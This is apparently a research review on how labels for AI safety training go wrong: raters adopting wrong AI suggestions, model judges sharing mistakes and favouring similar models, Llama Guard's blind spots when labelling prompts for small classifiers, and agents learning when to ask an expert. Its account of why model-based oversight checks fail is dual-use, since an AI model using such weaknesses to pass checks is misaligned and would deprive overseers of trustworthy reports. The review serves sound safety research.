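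The researchers tried nine forms of assistance on the uncertain sentences. When the AI was right, showing its evidence, reasoning and verdict raised individual raters' accuracy from 71% to 86%. But when it was wrong, the same display made them significantly less accurate than they were without help. Showing only the evidence raised accuracy to 79% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong.

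The benefit did not last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unassisted individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped significantly on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A labelling project would therefore need to keep comparing assisted and unassisted labellers.

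*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. One form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and did not change it significantly when the model was wrong. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's labels for tables of emissions data, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI corrected fewer of its mistakes. The AI's accuracy at the start of the task did not affect how people treated its later labels.

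These experiments mostly concern mistakes of fact or code, and people may treat warnings about danger differently. The results still give developers a reason to avoid showing labellers a suggested "safe" label, as the PKU-SafeRLHF team did with GPT-4's suggestions. A labeller who doubts an answer about medicines may drop the objection after seeing that a model approved it. Sending people only low-confidence cases leaves the same gap as relabelling only uncertain prompts, because nobody will see the answers that the AI is confidently wrong about.

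### When the labellers are models

Model labellers don't get tired, and they may have professional knowledge that crowd workers lack. But a panel of models can have shared blind spots, just as the models tested on Colombian law often chose the same wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. For safe-or-unsafe labels without probabilities, their measure reduces to

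κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes will agree on 82% of examples, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they are instead both wrong on 5%, they will agree on 90% and κ will be 0.44. As with Cohen's kappa, 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities, and counts different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as disagreement.

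Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after controlling for those models' accuracy. If a developer uses one model to check another, the check may therefore pass partly because both models make the same mistakes.

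A panel of model judges provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the mistakes of ten model judges had an average correlation of 0.206. By the formula for correlated votes, ten such judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when they are unanimous. Judges from different model families shared errors, though fewer than two judges that differed only in their random training seed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on how sentences relate in meaning and found them worth about two independent votes. Using more than five judges made almost no difference.

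Dissimilar mistakes can be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models gained more when their mistakes had been less like those of the smaller model. Average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while training on correct labels gave 86.3%. But the smaller models were right about some questions that the larger ones got wrong even after training on correct labels. A larger model that perfectly combined what it learned from correct labels with the smaller model's knowledge would have reached 89.2%.

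So a weak labeller can add knowledge as well as bring out what a stronger model already contains. A pharmacist with less overall knowledge than a large language model may still correct one of its blind spots. Goel and colleagues found correlations on multiple-choice tests, so they could not establish that dissimilarity caused the gains.

### Two blind spots in a model labeller

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, August 2026) shows how a developer can find and correct some of a model labeller's mistakes. The team wanted small safety classifiers that could run on ordinary computers. They had Llama Guard 3 8B, an existing safety model, label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, and trained the classifiers on its labels.

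The researchers noticed that Llama Guard made two consistent mistakes. It often failed to flag personal information in a dataset made up entirely of invented personal details, so they added the correct category to all 1,711 prompts from that dataset. It also marked as safe some prompts from two collections of deliberately harmful requests. For these, the researchers consulted a smaller version of Llama Guard and then the category in the original dataset. This recovered about 151 prompts, and they dropped another 90 that neither source resolved.

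They could find these mistakes because they knew where the prompts had come from. If a dataset contains only harmful requests, every "safe" label in it is wrong, no matter how many models agree. But this check works only for dangers that the dataset's builders had already recognised. Dropping the 90 unresolved prompts may also have removed some harmful ones that none of the available models flagged.

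The corrections made no measurable difference to the small classifier the researchers tested them on. They affected fewer than 3% of the training prompts, and the researchers trained only once on each version. On a separate test set with labels from other sources, Llama Guard missed 26% of the harmful prompts. The two small classifiers with a reported figure missed 23% and 29%, and the one that missed fewer also raised more false alarms. Harmful specialist advice, including medical advice, was among the weakest categories for both teacher and students. The researchers suspect that the category definitions were partly responsible.

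### Learning when to ask for help

A system that can't recognise a danger may still learn where its judgement is unreliable. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that move from a simplified simulation to a more complicated world. It uses "blind spot" to mean a situation that looks familiar to the agent but where its usual action could be unacceptable, so the term refers to the agent's blind spots rather than the labeller's.

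In one of their games, an agent learned to catch falling fruit. The researchers then added bad fruit that it should avoid, but the agent could see only where a fruit was, so good and bad fruit in the same position looked identical to it. If an expert labels the agent's action unacceptable even once in such a position, the position is a blind spot. No number of "acceptable" labels can prove it safe, because the expert may have seen only good fruit there. If one fruit in 20 is bad, 20 labels in a row will all be "acceptable" 36% of the time.

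The researchers combined these labels using a version of the Dawid–Skene model that assumes safe situations never receive an "unacceptable" label. A majority vote would have discarded the rare "unacceptable" labels. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict other blind spots, so that the agent could ask the expert what to do in those situations.

The results depended heavily on how the agent collected its labels. An expert who demonstrates the game stays away from bad fruit, so the agent never learns what happens near it. An expert who watches the agent play and corrects it sees the mistakes the agent actually makes. In the researchers' other game, a bird had to fly low near certain pipes that the agent couldn't tell apart from the rest. These are the results with an expert who objected only to serious mistakes:

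| When the agent asks for help | Reward | How often it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316.2 | 0% |
| When a model trained on reviewed demonstrations predicts a blind spot | −373.5 | 5% |
| When a model trained on corrections predicts a blind spot | −125.4 | 14% |
| Always | 12.7 | 100% |

The agent recovered more than half of its lost reward after learning from corrections, while asking for help 14% of the time. When it learned from reviewed demonstrations instead, it did worse than an agent that never asked for help.

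The method assumes that blind spots are related to something the agent can see. In the fruit game, bad fruit fell only on the right-hand side of the screen, so the agent could learn to ask for help there. A chatbot might learn to consult a pharmacist whenever a question involves two medicines. The expert in these experiments was a program that knew the correct action, but a human labeller who doesn't know that two medicines interact would never give the one "unacceptable" label that the method needs. A labeller who raises false alarms could also make the system ask for help far too often.

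In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use a robot's uncertainty to look for hazards that nobody has labelled. They train several networks to predict the result of each action. If the predictions differ too much, the robot treats the action as potentially unsafe and chooses one whose results it can predict more reliably. The researchers separate disagreement caused by a lack of training data from ordinary randomness, and they set the threshold using recordings of familiar situations. In simulation and in tests with a real robot arm, including a game of Jenga, the filter steered the robot away from failures that were missing from the training data.

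This could help when a danger looks unfamiliar, because the robot doesn't need an example of the failure. But a calmly worded answer that mentions two common medicines would look familiar even if the combination were dangerous, so nothing would prompt the system to ask anyone.
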